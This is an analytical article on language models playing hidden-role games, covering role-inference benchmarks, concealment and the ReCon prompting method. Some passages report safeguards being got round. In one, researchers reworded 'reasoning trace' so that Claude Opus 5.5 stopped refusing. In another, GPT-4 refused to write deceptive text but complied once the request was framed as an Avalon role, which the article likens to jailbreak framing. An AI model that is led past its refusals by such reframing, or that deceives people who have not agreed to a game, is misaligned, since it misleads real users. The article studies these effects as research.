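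The first scoring scheme encouraged models to suspect too many players. One of its five rewards gave full marks to a model that rated both Evil players as strongly suspicious, however it rated the others, so a model could earn the full reward by suspecting everybody. Another gave credit for writing out both explanations for each player, right or wrong. Models trained this way named about three suspects per round, although every game has exactly two Evil players. Saad and colleagues then changed the rewards so that Evil players had to receive more suspicion than Good ones, and the number of suspects fell to about two. With one version of the training, the share of games in which the model identified exactly the right pair rose from 33.3% to 64.0%, averaged over three runs.

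The best detector used the revised rewards and also learned to label each speaker's tactic. The table compares it with four leading models from 2026, which had no special training. To succeed, a model had to name both Evil players and nobody else at the end of the game.

| Reader | Games solved, of 25 | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained Qwen3-8B | 18 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | 0.74 |
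| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 0.62 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, same prompt | 12 | 0.72 |
| Reference answers | 23 | 0.96 |
| Two names at random | about 4 | 0.50 |

If the 25 games resemble the rest of the corpus, about eight of them could be solved by elimination from quest results alone. All four leading models solved more than that, so they were also using information from the talk, the votes or the choice of teams. This is an improvement on the models of 2023, which could infer almost nothing from votes and quest results alone.

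The order of the models is much less certain. With 25 games, 18 successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 52% to 86%, and 12 successes with a rate of about 30% to 67%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is probably better at this than an untrained model with eight billion parameters, and the sample is too small to show otherwise.

Claude's score also comes from a slightly different prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 at first refused to continue in 16 of the 25 games, and Anthropic's software attributed the refusals to attempts to extract the model's reasoning. After Saad and colleagues replaced phrases such as "reasoning trace" with "report", the model answered every time.

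All four models did better in short games than in long ones, although more quests should provide more evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol solved nine of the ten games that ended after three quests but only four of the ten that went to five. Claude Opus 5.5 solved nine of the short games and six of the long ones. The likely cause is the prompt, which contains only the current discussion and the votes and results from the latest three rounds. By the fifth quest, it omits the first two, so a model has only what survives of them in its own notes from the third and fourth rounds. The detector, which was trained on this format, solved seven of the short games and eight of the long ones. A leading model might do considerably better than the table suggests if the prompt included the whole record, which would easily fit.

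Relying on notes caused trouble for the trained models as well. During training, their prompts included the reference answers from earlier rounds, which often contain the solution. Copying the list of suspects from the reference answer one round before the end solves 18 of the 25 test games, as many as the best detector solved. In the main test, each model had to work from its own earlier notes, and most did much worse. One group of detectors solved 89.3% of the games with the reference notes and 33.3% with its own. Even the untrained Qwen3-8B reached 72.0% with the reference notes, which suggests that a high score can largely reflect reading someone else's conclusions rather than inferring roles from the game.

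### From written games back to human ones

Saad and colleagues ran their detectors on all 20 Avalon-NLU games to test whether the training carried over to human players. While converting the games, they found one whose log shows a quest failing with only Good players on it, which the rules don't allow. The detector was given each game from the viewpoint of one of the two Servants and had five other players to judge, so a random guess at the two Evil players would be right one time in ten.

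The detector that solved 18 of 25 written games solved 7 of 20 human ones. Without training, Qwen3-8B solved 4 with the same prompt and 8 with a slightly different one that left out the tactic labels. Across all the detectors, the results ranged from 4 to 11 games, with no clear benefit from reinforcement learning. On average, it did worse on the human games than imitation alone.

Saad and colleagues put more weight on F1 over all 82 rounds, where every trained detector beat the untrained model. The untrained model scored 0.43 to 0.46, and the trained versions averaged 0.53 to 0.60. Accusing all five other players in every round would give an F1 of 0.57, with a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1. The untrained model scored low mainly because it named only 1.2 to 1.6 suspects per round, so part of the gain comes from accusing more players. Some of the gain also looks like better judgment,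 since one group of detectors named about two players per round and about 58% of those accusations were correct, compared with 40% expected by chance.

The prompt mattered more than the training. A short prompt explained the rules for six players. A longer one also explained how to weigh evidence and how many players to name, and it gave a fuller history of proposals and votes. The untrained model solved one game with the short prompt and eight with the long one. Many earlier failures to identify roles may also be partly due to prompts that didn't make clear what form of answer would count.

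The leading models were tested only on the written games, so their scores can't be compared with those of the human readers in Avalon-NLU. It remains unclear how well a model from late 2026 would do on games in which six people try to fool each other.

### Following one player's suspicions

Naming the Evil players requires role beliefs. A reading test can also cover nested beliefs if someone wrote down what a player was thinking at the time. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for one player in *InMind*. They recorded 30 six-player games held over voice chat in Mandarin, with the same roles as in Avalon-NLU. One experienced player, the "subject", played in 25 of the games and watched the other five from another player's point of view. After each round he noted whom he suspected, why, and what he planned to do next, and after each game he wrote a short review.

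Eleven models read the subject's notes on the games he had watched and summarized how he reasons. They then had to apply this summary to the games he had played. All eleven date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them.

The first task was to identify the subject among the six anonymous players. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, succeeded 24% of the time, and most other models scored close to the one in six expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 16%, the same as a simple program that compared the wording of the notes with that of each player's speech. The summaries were often too vague to help. For example, GLM-4-9B described the subject as "logical and objective", which would fit many Avalon players.

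Another task comes closer to testing nested belief. Li and colleagues blanked out the player numbers in the subject's notes, such as the 2 in "I suspect P2 is Evil", and had the models fill them in. The right answer is whoever the subject suspected, even if that suspicion was wrong. DeepSeek-R1 filled in 50.3% of the blanks correctly, GPT-4o 44.0% and the small Qwen2.5-7B 25.4%.

Some blanks can be filled without understanding what the subject was thinking. If a note quotes a remark, anyone who has read the transcript can identify the speaker, and sometimes everybody at the table suspects the same person. DeepSeek-R1's score of 50.3% therefore probably overstates how well it followed the subject's thinking. Adding the subject's notes from the previous round is a more telling test, because people rarely start afresh each round and a reader who follows their suspicions should find those notes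 very helpful. No model gained more than 1.7 percentage points from the notes, and seven of the eleven did slightly worse.

The models also had to fill in names in the review that the subject wrote after each game. They did well when they could see his notes from each round and much worse when they couldn't. Three human experts stayed accurate either way. In a typical line, the subject writes that a certain player never voiced any doubt and was probably hiding something. To identify that player, a reader has to notice who expressed no doubt over several rounds, which no single message in the transcript shows.

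Finally, the models had to assign a role to every player as the game went on. They did best when they had the subject's notes. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that such notes support role inference even when they are biased or incomplete. That may be true, but the notes often include guesses at the roles, such as the guidelines' example "I think 1 is Percival". As with AVCORP's reference answers, a model can improve its score by copying someone else's conclusions. Whether the prompt addressed the model as the subject or as an onlooker made little difference.

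One person's habits can't show how well models adapt to different styles of reasoning, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the notes are subjective. But as in the other reading tests, these models were much better at using a suspicion that someone had already stated than at forming one from scattered events.

Other benchmarks give broadly similar but less detailed results. Avalon-ToM-Bench, from August 2026, reportedly tested 28 models on four tasks and found them strong on the rules but weak on social reasoning. *Beyond Survival* (2025) scored models on Werewolf by comparing their votes and role guesses, among other things, with the strategies of human players, and about half the models scored below 0.50. Results were more favourable in Among Us, a video game with hidden impostors. Mirakhor (2026) asked models for their beliefs at fixed points in more than 8,700 games and found those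 beliefs well calibrated, meaning the models' confidence roughly matched how often they were right.

### What Merlin would never propose

Percival has to interpret moves in light of what other players know. Suppose Fay is Percival in a six-player game. She learns at the start that Gus and Hana are Merlin and Morgana, but not which is which. Hana leads the second quest, which takes three players, and proposes herself, Gus and a Servant.

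Hana's apparent trust in Gus doesn't help Fay tell which of them is Merlin, because Hana might have reason to look trusting in either role. Fay does better to ask what Hana would have known in each role. If Hana is Merlin, then Gus is Morgana, and Hana would knowingly be sending a saboteur on the quest. If Hana is Morgana, then Gus is Merlin, but Hana doesn't know that and sees him as just one of four Good players. Merlin would hardly ever propose this team and Morgana easily might, so Hana is probably Morgana and Gus is probably Merlin.

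How sure Fay can be depends on how the two would behave. Say that Morgana leaves the Assassin at home and picks two of the four Good players at random. Her team then includes Merlin half the time. Say also that Merlin, to hide what he knows, puts Morgana on his team one time in ten. Fay started out with even odds, so by Bayes' rule the probability that Hana is Morgana is now

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83.

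If Hana had left Gus out, the same assumptions would give a probability of only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64 that she is Merlin. Leaving him out is weaker evidence because Morgana does it half the time by accident.

Morgana can't easily avoid proposing a team with Merlin on it, because she doesn't know who Merlin is. Merlin can hide what he knows by occasionally proposing a team that includes an Evil player. This might mislead the Assassin, but it also risks convincing Percival that Merlin is Morgana.

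The proposal means much less to anyone else at the table. A Servant doesn't know that Gus and Hana are the two players Percival saw, so to him it is an ordinary team of three. An outside reader doesn't know either, and the models in Avalon-NLU read the games as outsiders. AVCORP's written games have no Merlin, Percival or Morgana, and its detectors read the human games from a Servant's point of view. InMind includes games from Percival's point of view, but its subject drew that role in only three of his 25 games.

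## Concealing a role: Merlin and the Evil players

Fay could learn something from Hana's proposal because Merlin would rarely make it. The Assassin uses the same reasoning to look for Merlin, and Good players use it to look for Evil ones. Merlin and the Evil players therefore both need to hide their roles, but the behavior that reveals Merlin differs from the behavior that reveals an Evil player.

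Evil players must look Good while they sabotage quests, but only Evil players can play fail cards. In the five-player example, if Ben, the Assassin, plays a fail on a two-player quest with Ada, she knows he is Evil. On a three-player quest with Ada and Cleo, a fail leaves Ada and Cleo with two suspects each. If Ben and Eve, the other Evil player, are both on a team with Ada, one of them should play a success, because two fails would expose them both. But they can't agree on who will do it, because all discussion is public.

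Evil players can also avoid suspicion by letting early quests succeed, but only twice. If a third quest succeeds, Evil can win only if the Assassin correctly identifies Merlin.

Merlin can give himself away by being right too often. Dan, as Merlin, wants Ada and Cleo to choose teams with no Evil players, but each correct vote or accusation is a sign that he knows more than they do. He can't just keep quiet and vote at random, because hiding his role doesn't help Good if Good loses the quests.

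### How correct votes expose Merlin

Ben knows who is Evil, so he can mark each vote as right or wrong as soon as he sees it. A vote is right if it rejects a team with an Evil player or approves a team without one. Dan's friends, Ada and Cleo, can't mark votes like this, so they learn less from his voting record than Ben, his enemy, does.

An example with assumed numbers shows how fast the evidence builds up. Dan votes correctly on four teams, while Ada and Cleo each have a 0.6 probability of voting correctly on each team, independently of each other. Each Servant then has probability q = 0.6<sup>4</sup> = 0.13 of a perfect record after four votes. After Good wins three quests, Ben picks at random among the players with perfect records.

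| Servants with perfect records | Probability | Ben's chance of picking Merlin |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − q)<sup>2</sup> = 0.758 | 1 |
| One | 2q(1 − q) = 0.226 | 1/2 |
| Both | q<sup>2</sup> = 0.017 | 1/3 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives Ben about an 88% chance of finding Merlin, compared with 33% if he ignores the votes and guesses. One vote raises his chance to 52%, two to 68% and three to 80%.

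Dan can protect himself by voting wrongly on purpose. If he does this in one of the four votes, and Ben picks whoever has the best record, Ben's chance of picking him drops to about 50%. With two wrong votes it drops to 13%, which is worse than guessing at random. An Assassin who expects this trick will stop trusting the best record, so Merlin can't use it in every game.

Wrong votes also make Good lose quests. If Ben and Eve vote like AvalonBench's bots, a team with an Evil player on it needs only one more vote to pass. It always passes if Dan approves it to hide his role. If he rejects it, it passes only when at least one Servant approves it, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6<sup>2</sup>).

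The Servants can make Merlin harder to find by voting more accurately. If Ada and Cleo voted correctly 80% of the time instead of 60%, they would match Dan's record more often, and Ben would find him only 65% of the time. This suggests that Merlin should hide most in the early votes, when a Servant has no evidence and a correct vote looks suspicious. After a few quests have failed, any attentive Servant might vote the same way as Merlin.

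The illustration leaves out discussion, which can give Merlin away faster. Servants can also use discussion to draw the Assassin's attention to themselves, though Li and colleagues advise them not to voice too much suspicion, to help keep Merlin hidden.

### Hints that everyone can hear

*SNEAK* (2026) tests a simpler version of Merlin's problem using the party game Chameleon, in which every player except the chameleon knows which word on a list is the secret one. A language model has to write a message of one to five words that shows it knows the word without revealing it. Other models then play an ally and the chameleon.

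In Chameleon, an ally already knows the secret, so a faint hint can mean more to him than to the chameleon. In Avalon, the Servants share no secret with Merlin. Ben can work out anything Ada can from Dan's hints, and he can also check it against what he knows about the Evil team. Percival, unlike a Servant, has only two candidates for Merlin, so a small hint may be enough for him to tell them apart.

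Merlin's safest way to help is to argue from public evidence. If Ben was on a failed quest, Dan can point to that quest, as any Servant could. Dan can use his private knowledge to pick the public clues that point in the right direction, without mentioning that knowledge. To do this well, a model must keep track of which facts are public and which only Merlin knows, and then argue only from the public ones.

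### GPT-3.5 gives the game away

The earliest live games show little of this skill. *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports two sets of ten games played by GPT-3.5 agents. Each game had six players: Merlin, Percival, two Servants, Morgana and the Assassin. Before speaking, the paper's agents privately summarized the game, analysed the other players, made a plan and chose an action. Their opponents were simpler GPT-3.5 agents that Lan and colleagues adapted from a Werewolf program.

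ChatGPT then classified whether each player disclosed their role, claimed a false one or kept quiet about it in the first round of each game. Players often disclosed their roles, especially Good players. Merlin and Percival also shared too much of what they knew, whether played by the new agents or the older ones. Merlin frequently confronted Morgana and the Assassin, which came close to revealing his identity to the Assassin. This was especially risky because the rules in these games let the Assassin guess who Merlin was at the end of any round.

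Even so, the new agents won nine of their ten games as Good. Their Merlin survived because he had weak opponents. When the older agents played Evil, only 36.5% of the cards they played on quests were fails, compared with 84.0% for the new agents. The win rate therefore shows little about how well Merlin hid. (The software also counted any unclear answer on a quest as a fail, so some of the sabotage may have been accidental.)

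Lan and colleagues found it striking that Morgana claimed a false identity in 10% of games and the Assassin in 15%, which would be two and three games if the figures cover all 20. They called this spontaneous because it wasn't part of the agents' initial strategy. But the sample prompt they printed for Morgana includes the instruction "You always pretend to be a loyal servant". Morgana follows it in an example of deception from the paper, beginning a speech with "As a loyal servant".

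On that reading, Morgana complied surprisingly rarely. The 10% figure probably understates how often she tried to hide her role, since keeping quiet about it also hides it. But she seldom lied outright about it in the first round, even though she was instructed to lie in every game and could plan the lie in private.

After each game, the agents wrote suggestions for playing their role better and used them to revise their strategy. Without this step, the Evil players quarrelled too much with the others. With it, they cooperated more, as an Evil player must to pass for Good. It is less clear whether the step helped them win. Evil won ten and eight games in two sets of ten with the step, and six and nine in two sets without it, but the opponents' setup was not the same in every set.

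### GPT-5.1 hides better, or guesses worse

Ellawela's 188 games between copies of GPT-5.1, a much newer model, fall into four groups:

| Games | Players | Memory of earlier games | Reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | Yes | Low |
| 60 | 5 to 10 | Yes | Low |
| 60 | 5 to 10 | No | Low |
| 18 | 5 | Yes | Six games each at low, medium and high |

Here too, the prompts called for deception, with a reminder for Evil players to "deceive and create confusion while appearing trustworthy" and an instruction for Merlin to guide the team subtly.

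Ellawela gives the win rates and the share of correct guesses at Merlin for the 60 games with memory and varying numbers of players. These figures work out to 25 guesses by the Assassin's side, five of them correct. Random guesses among the Good players would have been right about six times. The human Assassins in Stepputtis and colleagues' games did far better than chance.

So GPT-5.1 as Merlin revealed nothing that GPT-5.1 as Assassin could use, even though the Evil players discussed Merlin's identity before guessing. In AvalonBench, by contrast, GPT-3.5 sometimes announced its role when it spoke as Merlin. But in self-play, the GPT-5.1 result could reflect either a careful Merlin or an inattentive Assassin. Having human Assassins guess from the same transcripts would help distinguish between these explanations.

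The 18 games with varying effort show a weak trend in the opposite direction. The Assassin was right in 67% of guesses at low effort, 75% at medium and 100% at high. Each figure is based on three or four guesses, and the low-effort figure is far above the 20% in the larger set, so the trend looks like noise. Ellawela draws no firm conclusion from it either.

#### Waiting before the first sabotage

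Reasoning effort had a more visible effect on Evil's timing. GPT-5.1 has a setting that controls how much it reasons before it answers. On average it took 7.5 seconds per decision at low effort, 37.5 at medium and 107 at high. Evil players let early quests succeed in five of six games at medium effort and four of six at high effort (75% overall). They did so in 27 of the 76 five-player games at low effort (36%). In one medium-effort game, an Evil player called Eve passed the first and third quests before she sabotaged one.

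Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, though 12 games is a small sample and the players remembered earlier games, so one game could influence the next. Raising effort above the medium setting brought no further increase. The percentages also depend on opportunity, because an Evil player can let a quest succeed only if a leader puts him on it. Ellawela reports how often Evil waited, but not whether waiting helped it win. Letting an early quest succeed makes sense only if the trust Evil gains is worth more than the point Good gets.

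#### What players remember about one another

In the games with memory, everyone learned all the roles at the end. Each agent then wrote an assessment of its own play and a short observation about each of the others. It received its last three self-assessments and its collected observations when the next game began.

The agents used these notes in their discussions, where Ellawela found 105 references to earlier games over the 50 games with the same five players. In the third game, for instance, Bob preferred a team of Alice and Diana because both tended to play straightforwardly at the start. By game 35, players had begun to warn against relying on the past, and Bob pointed out that it could be a trap if one of the trusted players was now Evil.

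Players with better reputations also got more places on teams. After 20 games, Ellawela ranked players by the number of favourable words in the notes about them. In the remaining 30 games, the top two players filled 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the 103 filled by the bottom two. Excluding the times when leaders chose themselves reduced the gap to 38%.

This is limited evidence of personality, because all five players were the same model with the same prompts. They differed mainly in the roles they drew, the moves they made and what the others wrote about them. A player who drew Good more often in the first 20 games would receive more praise. One who drew Good more often in the last 30 might also go on more quests, and Ellawela's comparison doesn't adjust for that.

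The same caution applies to the finding that reputations depend on role. Agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was Good and never after games in which he was Evil. But they wrote this after learning his role, and few people would call a player straightforward once they knew he had lied throughout the game. To show that Bob behaves recognizably differently as Evil, the agents would have to describe him before learning his role.

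A good reputation helps an Evil player hide, but a record of past lies makes hiding harder. Evil won 40 of the 60 games with memory and 48 of the 60 without, so memory may have hurt Evil slightly overall, though the difference could be due to chance.

### Concealment in two related games

In Secret Hitler, unlike in Avalon, hidden players can blame the cards for a suspicious move. In the five-player version, three Liberals face a Fascist and Hitler, who know each other's roles. A president draws three policy cards in secret and passes two to a chancellor, who enacts one. A Fascist who enacts a fascist policy can claim, sometimes truthfully, that he had no other card.

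Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, tested five open-weight models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The best of these are well behind the leading models of late 2026. Each model played at least 100 five-player games with four bots, which chose their moves using a running reputation score for each other player. A language model wrote the bots' messages.

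The models won 80% to 97% of their games as Hitler but only 24% to 59% as the Fascist. Hitler can win by being elected chancellor once three fascist policies are in place, so his best plan is to behave like an agreeable Liberal until then. The Fascist has to push fascist policies through and then explain them. Bauer concludes that models are good at seeming agreeable and poor at active deception. Avalon has a similar difference between an Evil player who waits and one who has to account for a failed quest.

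To measure concealment directly, Bauer had Llama 3.3 70B read what a hidden player had said and done and, after each round, guess the player's role. A wrong guess or an answer of "unknown" counted as a success for the hidden player. Concealment scores fell as the games went on, but part of that fall would happen to any player, because Llama often answers "unknown" in the first round and has more evidence in each later one.

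The models built to reason at length hid their roles worse than the others, although they won more games. Some of their private reasoning ended up in the public chat. In some cases, the software cut off a long chain of reasoning before its end marker and then treated the text as speech. A model exposed this way may have understood what it needed to hide, and fixing the software would raise its score without any change to the model.

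*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) tested much stronger models on Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Werewolf in which a Demon secretly kills a player each night and everyone votes each day on whom to execute. The Good team wins by executing the Demon. Many players have special powers, and some of the information they receive is false. Patel ran 386 games, with copies of one model playing all the Good roles and copies of another playing all the Evil ones.

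OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest rating. Its lead over Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February corresponds to winning about 92% of their games. That figure combines play as Good and Evil, so it doesn't measure concealment alone. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language summary of the results, attributes OpenAI's advantage to its play as Good, where its models give less weight to isolated evidence. The two companies' models are almost level as Evil.

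The transcripts give more detail on how the models hide. In one game, GPT-6 Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a Good role that learns who might be Evil. An Evil teammate, whose power would still help Evil after his death, privately suggested that the Demon accuse him. The Demon did, and the Good players executed the teammate. One of them then used a power to confirm that he had been Evil, which made the Demon the most trusted player in the game, and Evil won.

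In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played an Evil character who would become the new Demon if the old one died. When the other players were about to execute the old Demon, Claude noted in its private reasoning that the town would have no way of knowing about the succession, and it joined the accusers. Evil also wins immediately if the town executes the real Saint. Claude told the others that if the game continued after the execution, the player claiming to be the Saint must have lied and should be executed next. The Saint agreed, sure that the game was about to end.

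Both plans rely on nested beliefs. The Evil players predicted what others would conclude from an event that had not yet happened, and arranged for that conclusion to be wrong. In the second game, we can read the Evil player's belief in her private reasoning and see how she used it in her public speech. Most Avalon experiments lack this pair of records.

Patel chose these games because they impressed him, so they show what the models can do rather than what they usually do. Clocktower allows private conversations, and the first plan depended on one. Without one, Ben and Eve would have to arrange a similar sacrifice in front of the players they meant to fool.

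### What an assigned lie shows

A model that conceals a role in these games is doing what it was asked to do, but whether it complies can depend on how it is asked. In 2023, Wang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 refused when they told it directly to write deceptive text, but wrote a deceptive message that followed the same logic when they gave it an Evil role in Avalon.

Wang and colleagues saw this as a gap in safety training. They suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to steer a model's responses, taught GPT-4 to avoid certain content but not to recognize the same reasoning in a different setting. They compare the effect to a known trick in which a user gets a forbidden answer by calling the request a research experiment. If calling a request a game works equally well, a malicious user can get help with a fraud by describing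 it as a game.

A good reply is that people who play Avalon have agreed that anyone may lie about their role. If Ben claims to be a Servant, Ada has no right to expect the truth, and she would be annoyed if he confessed to being Evil, because it would spoil the game. Lying usually wrongs someone by abusing trust that the speaker invited, which a bluff in an agreed game doesn't do. On this view, GPT-4 was sensible to distinguish a request to deceive someone from a move in a game. Refusing to bluff would make a model worse to play with without making it more honest.

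The reply fails if the game is not real, either because the listeners have not agreed to play or because the "game" produces a message that somebody will send to a stranger. Researchers could test whether a model's behavior reflects this difference by keeping the wording of an Avalon request and changing only who will receive the message and what that person has agreed to. A model that bluffs only because the listeners have agreed to play should stop when the recipient is no longer a player, while a model that responds to the game label alone will continue. The single pair of requests in Wang and colleagues' example fits both explanations.

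GPT-4 was able to write deceptive text despite its refusal, since it wrote some a moment later when the task was described differently. Avalon can reveal this capability, but it shows very little about a model's disposition, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice, because the rules and usually the prompt already call for deception. Ellawela's Evil players are following instructions when they gain trust and then sabotage a quest, so their behavior doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 would mislead a user who had asked for the truth.

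Poor concealment is just as hard to interpret. Bauer attributes the models' weak Fascist play to a conflict between the honesty that training rewards and the deception that the role requires. If so, the models could deceive better than they did in these games, and a user who removed their reluctance to deceive would see that ability. But the same models may simply have been bad at planning several rounds ahead. In AvalonBench, an instruction in the role prompt not to pose as other roles could also have weakened concealment, even in a model with no reluctance to deceive.

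Bauer's experiment can't distinguish reluctance to deceive from inability, because it doesn't vary the honesty training. A fairer test would compare versions of one model from before and after that training, with both playing the Fascist and the Liberal against the same bots. If honesty is the obstacle, the later version should play the Fascist worse than the earlier one but play the Liberal about equally well.

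## Recursive contemplation: prompting a model to take other players' view

Early models often revealed Merlin's identity because they weren't made to predict how other players would interpret their words before speaking. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tried to fix this with prompts alone. Their method, recursive contemplation (ReCon), has the model draft a speech, predict how the other roles would interpret it, and rewrite it before anyone else sees it. The paper appeared under a new title in the 2024 Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

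Wang and colleagues had seen three weaknesses in ordinary chain-of-thought play. Good players fell for bad arguments, as when an Assassin suggested swapping a Good player for an Evil one to "balance" the team and a Servant agreed. Merlin told the other players what he knew. Evil players didn't disclose their plans, so a person supervising the model couldn't tell that Morgana had left the Assassin off a team to win the Good players' trust.

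ReCon forms role beliefs and nested beliefs in separate steps, so researchers can remove either step and see how play changes. These comparisons should help show what a weak player lacks, but the 2023 experiments often changed several things at once.

### How the agent writes a speech

The games have six players: Merlin, Percival, two Servants, Morgana and the Assassin. Before each speech, the agent goes through five steps, given here in plain notation:

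1. G′ = Guess(H, I, G)
2. T = Think(H, I, G′, p)
3. S = Speak(T, G′, H, I, p)
4. O = View(S, I, H)
5. T′, S′ = Refine(T, S, H, O, I, p)

H is the discussion so far, I is the player's private information and G is the player's latest guess at everyone's role. T is a private thought, S is a speech, and O is an estimate of how the other roles would take that speech. p is the task prompt, such as a request to comment on a proposed team. A prime marks an updated version. The model reads the items in brackets and writes the item on the left. Only the final speech, S′, joins H, where the other players can read it.

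Steps 1 to 3 are the "formulation" stage, and steps 4 and 5 are the "refinement" stage. A single prompt covers both thinking and speaking, so each speech takes four prompts.

The prompt for the guess tells the model to consider quest results, its own earlier guesses and any player who has admitted to an Evil role. The model marks each guess "Certain" or "Unknown", so it cannot record degrees of suspicion. In the five-player example, the failed quest gives Cleo more reason to suspect Ada and Ben than Dan and Eve, but she would have to mark all four "Unknown".

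This step produces a set of beliefs about the other players' roles, because the model is prompted only for those roles. Wang and colleagues call it a "first-order perspective transition" and describe it more broadly as inferring what others are thinking.

The "second-order" transition, View, produces a limited kind of nested belief. The agent considers how each role, rather than each player, would react, and its role guesses are not among the inputs. Merlin can therefore consider how an Assassin would interpret his speech without considering what Player 4 in particular suspects. Only the role guesses and the public discussion carry over to the agent's next turn, so Merlin has to work out again each time how suspicious he already looks.

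### Merlin objects to Morgana's team

A game log published by Wang and colleagues begins with Player 1 (Morgana) proposing a team of herself and Player 3 (Percival). Player 2 (Merlin) speaks next. The log contains only public speeches and moves, so the private steps below are invented to show how the method works.

When guessing roles, Merlin already knows that Players 1 and 5 are Evil, so he can mark Players 3, 4 and 6 as Good, but he can't tell which of them is Percival. In his private thought, he decides to oppose the team because Player 1 could sabotage the quest. His draft speech reads, "Player 1 is Evil, so I will vote against this team."

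He then considers how each role would hear it. No quest has taken place yet, so the Assassin would see that Player 2 knows something he shouldn't and probably conclude that he is Merlin. Percival would conclude the same, which would help Good. A Servant would hear an accusation with no evidence behind it. The danger from the Assassin outweighs the help to Percival, so Merlin rewrites the speech around a reason that any player could give.

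In the log, Player 2 says that the players are still learning one another's styles and asks for a team of people who have raised no concerns so far, without revealing his role. He then votes against the team along with Players 4, 5 and 6, so his vote doesn't stand out. Player 5, the Assassin, has voted against his own partner's team.

The speech also fails to help Percival, who knows that Players 1 and 2 are Merlin and Morgana but not which is which. Merlin's objection is so vague that it hides him from Percival as well as from the Assassin. Percival sides with Player 1 and adds that he hopes Player 2 will contribute more.

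In the next few votes, two players also vote against a team they have just endorsed. Merlin proposes Players 3 and 6, who are both Good. Player 3 calls the team suitable but votes against it. Player 3 then proposes the same pair, and Player 6 says the team seems apt but also votes against it. The proposal passes anyway, and the quest succeeds. ReCon's five steps end with a speech, while the vote comes from a separate prompt, so rewriting a speech does not ensure a matching vote.

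### Good's win rate rises and falls again

Wang and colleagues tested ReCon on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and Anthropic's Claude 2. They also tried Llama 2 70B, but it consistently failed to put its votes in the required format. The baseline agents used chain of thought. All these models are long obsolete, so the win rates below are only of historical interest.

| Good's agents | Evil's agents | Good wins |
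|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, GPT-3.5 | Chain of thought | 15.0% |
| Chain of thought, GPT-4 | Chain of thought, presumably | 40.0% |
| ReCon, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Chain of thought | 83.3% |
| ReCon | ReCon | 19.4% |

A rise from 15.0% to 83.3% is far too large to be due to chance, even with few games. The percentages suggest that few were played, since 15.0% could be 3 wins in 20 and 83.3% could be 15 in 18.

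But when Evil also used ReCon, Good's win rate fell to 19.4%, almost where it started. Wang and colleagues report that Evil won 70.6% of those games, which leaves 10% unaccounted for. A misprint is a more likely explanation than unfinished games, which could have occurred because ChatGPT sometimes broke the required answer format. No single set of 100 games or fewer can produce both percentages, and the other results seem to come from much smaller sets. If Evil won 80.6%, the two figures would add up to 100% and would fit 7 and 29 wins in 36 games. If Good won 29.4%, they would fit 5 and 12 wins in 17. The figures may also come from different sets of games, because Wang and colleagues took them from two charts, one for each side.

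Whichever explanation is right, ReCon did not favour Good much when both sides had it. Wang and colleagues conclude in their ethics statement that ReCon helps players detect deception more than it helps them deceive, based on a comparison with games in which both sides used chain of thought. But Good's win rate rose only from 15.0% to 19.4%, about one extra win in 20 games, which is no evidence of a difference. Even 29.4% would be weak evidence with so few games.

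Their main tests also gave the two sides different opponents. When Good used ReCon, it played against Evil agents that used chain of thought. When Evil used ReCon, it played against Good agents that also used ReCon. Wang and colleagues chose weaker opponents for Good because Evil has the advantage in Avalon, and they wanted ReCon's effect to stand out. This makes the raw win rates misleading, but a rough comparison suggests that ReCon helped whichever side used it. Against Good players with ReCon, Evil won about 17% of games with chain of thought and 71% to 81% with ReCon. That gain of 54 to 64 percentage points is close to Good's gain of 68 points against chain-of-thought opponents.

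The prompts also made Evil players easier to catch by directing them to fail quests by default, even at the risk of exposing themselves. This discourages the "sleeper agent" trick of letting a quest succeed to gain trust. In one published example, Players 1 and 2 go on a quest that fails, and Player 2 then goes on one that succeeds. Player 1 suggests that Player 2 may have caused the failure, but a Servant using ReCon disagrees, saying that Player 2 has proved reliable. Player 1 is in fact Evil, but the Servant's argument works only against opponents who rarely let a quest succeed. Human Evil players often do, so they would fool the same Servant more easily.

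### A stronger model did the rewriting

ReCon's agents also used a better model than most of their rivals. In the ChatGPT version, GPT-3.5 wrote the first thoughts and drafts, and GPT-4 rewrote them. The baseline agents used GPT-3.5 throughout.

Wang and colleagues recognized this problem and tested chain of thought with GPT-4 alone. It won 40.0% of games, so switching to the stronger model added 25 points. ReCon won 83.3%, more than twice as often, and the difference is probably real even with about 20 games in each setting. ReCon's prompts therefore improved results beyond what the stronger model achieved with ordinary prompting.

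The tests that removed parts of the method are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that every part raised the win rate in every setting. The two perspective steps mattered most for Good, while the refinement stage mattered more for Evil. But in the ChatGPT version, removing refinement also removed GPT-4, so part of the loss may come from using a weaker model. The Claude results are easier to interpret because Claude 2 seems to have performed every step. ReCon did best there too.

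Prompting the agents to act more like human players had a smaller effect. Their speech had been too formal to pass for human. When Wang and colleagues prompted them to talk more like human players, Good's win rate fell from 83.3% to 77.8%, and it fell to 70.0% when they were also prompted to think like human players. These rates could be 15 wins in 18 games, 14 in 18 and 14 in 20. If so few games were played, the drop could easily be due to chance.

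### Modelling minds or just thinking longer

ReCon gives a model several advantages besides prompting it to consider other players' perspectives. The model gets more prompts per speech, a chance to correct its first answer, and a list of role guesses that carries over between turns. It can also think privately, which the speakers in AvalonBench could not do during discussion.

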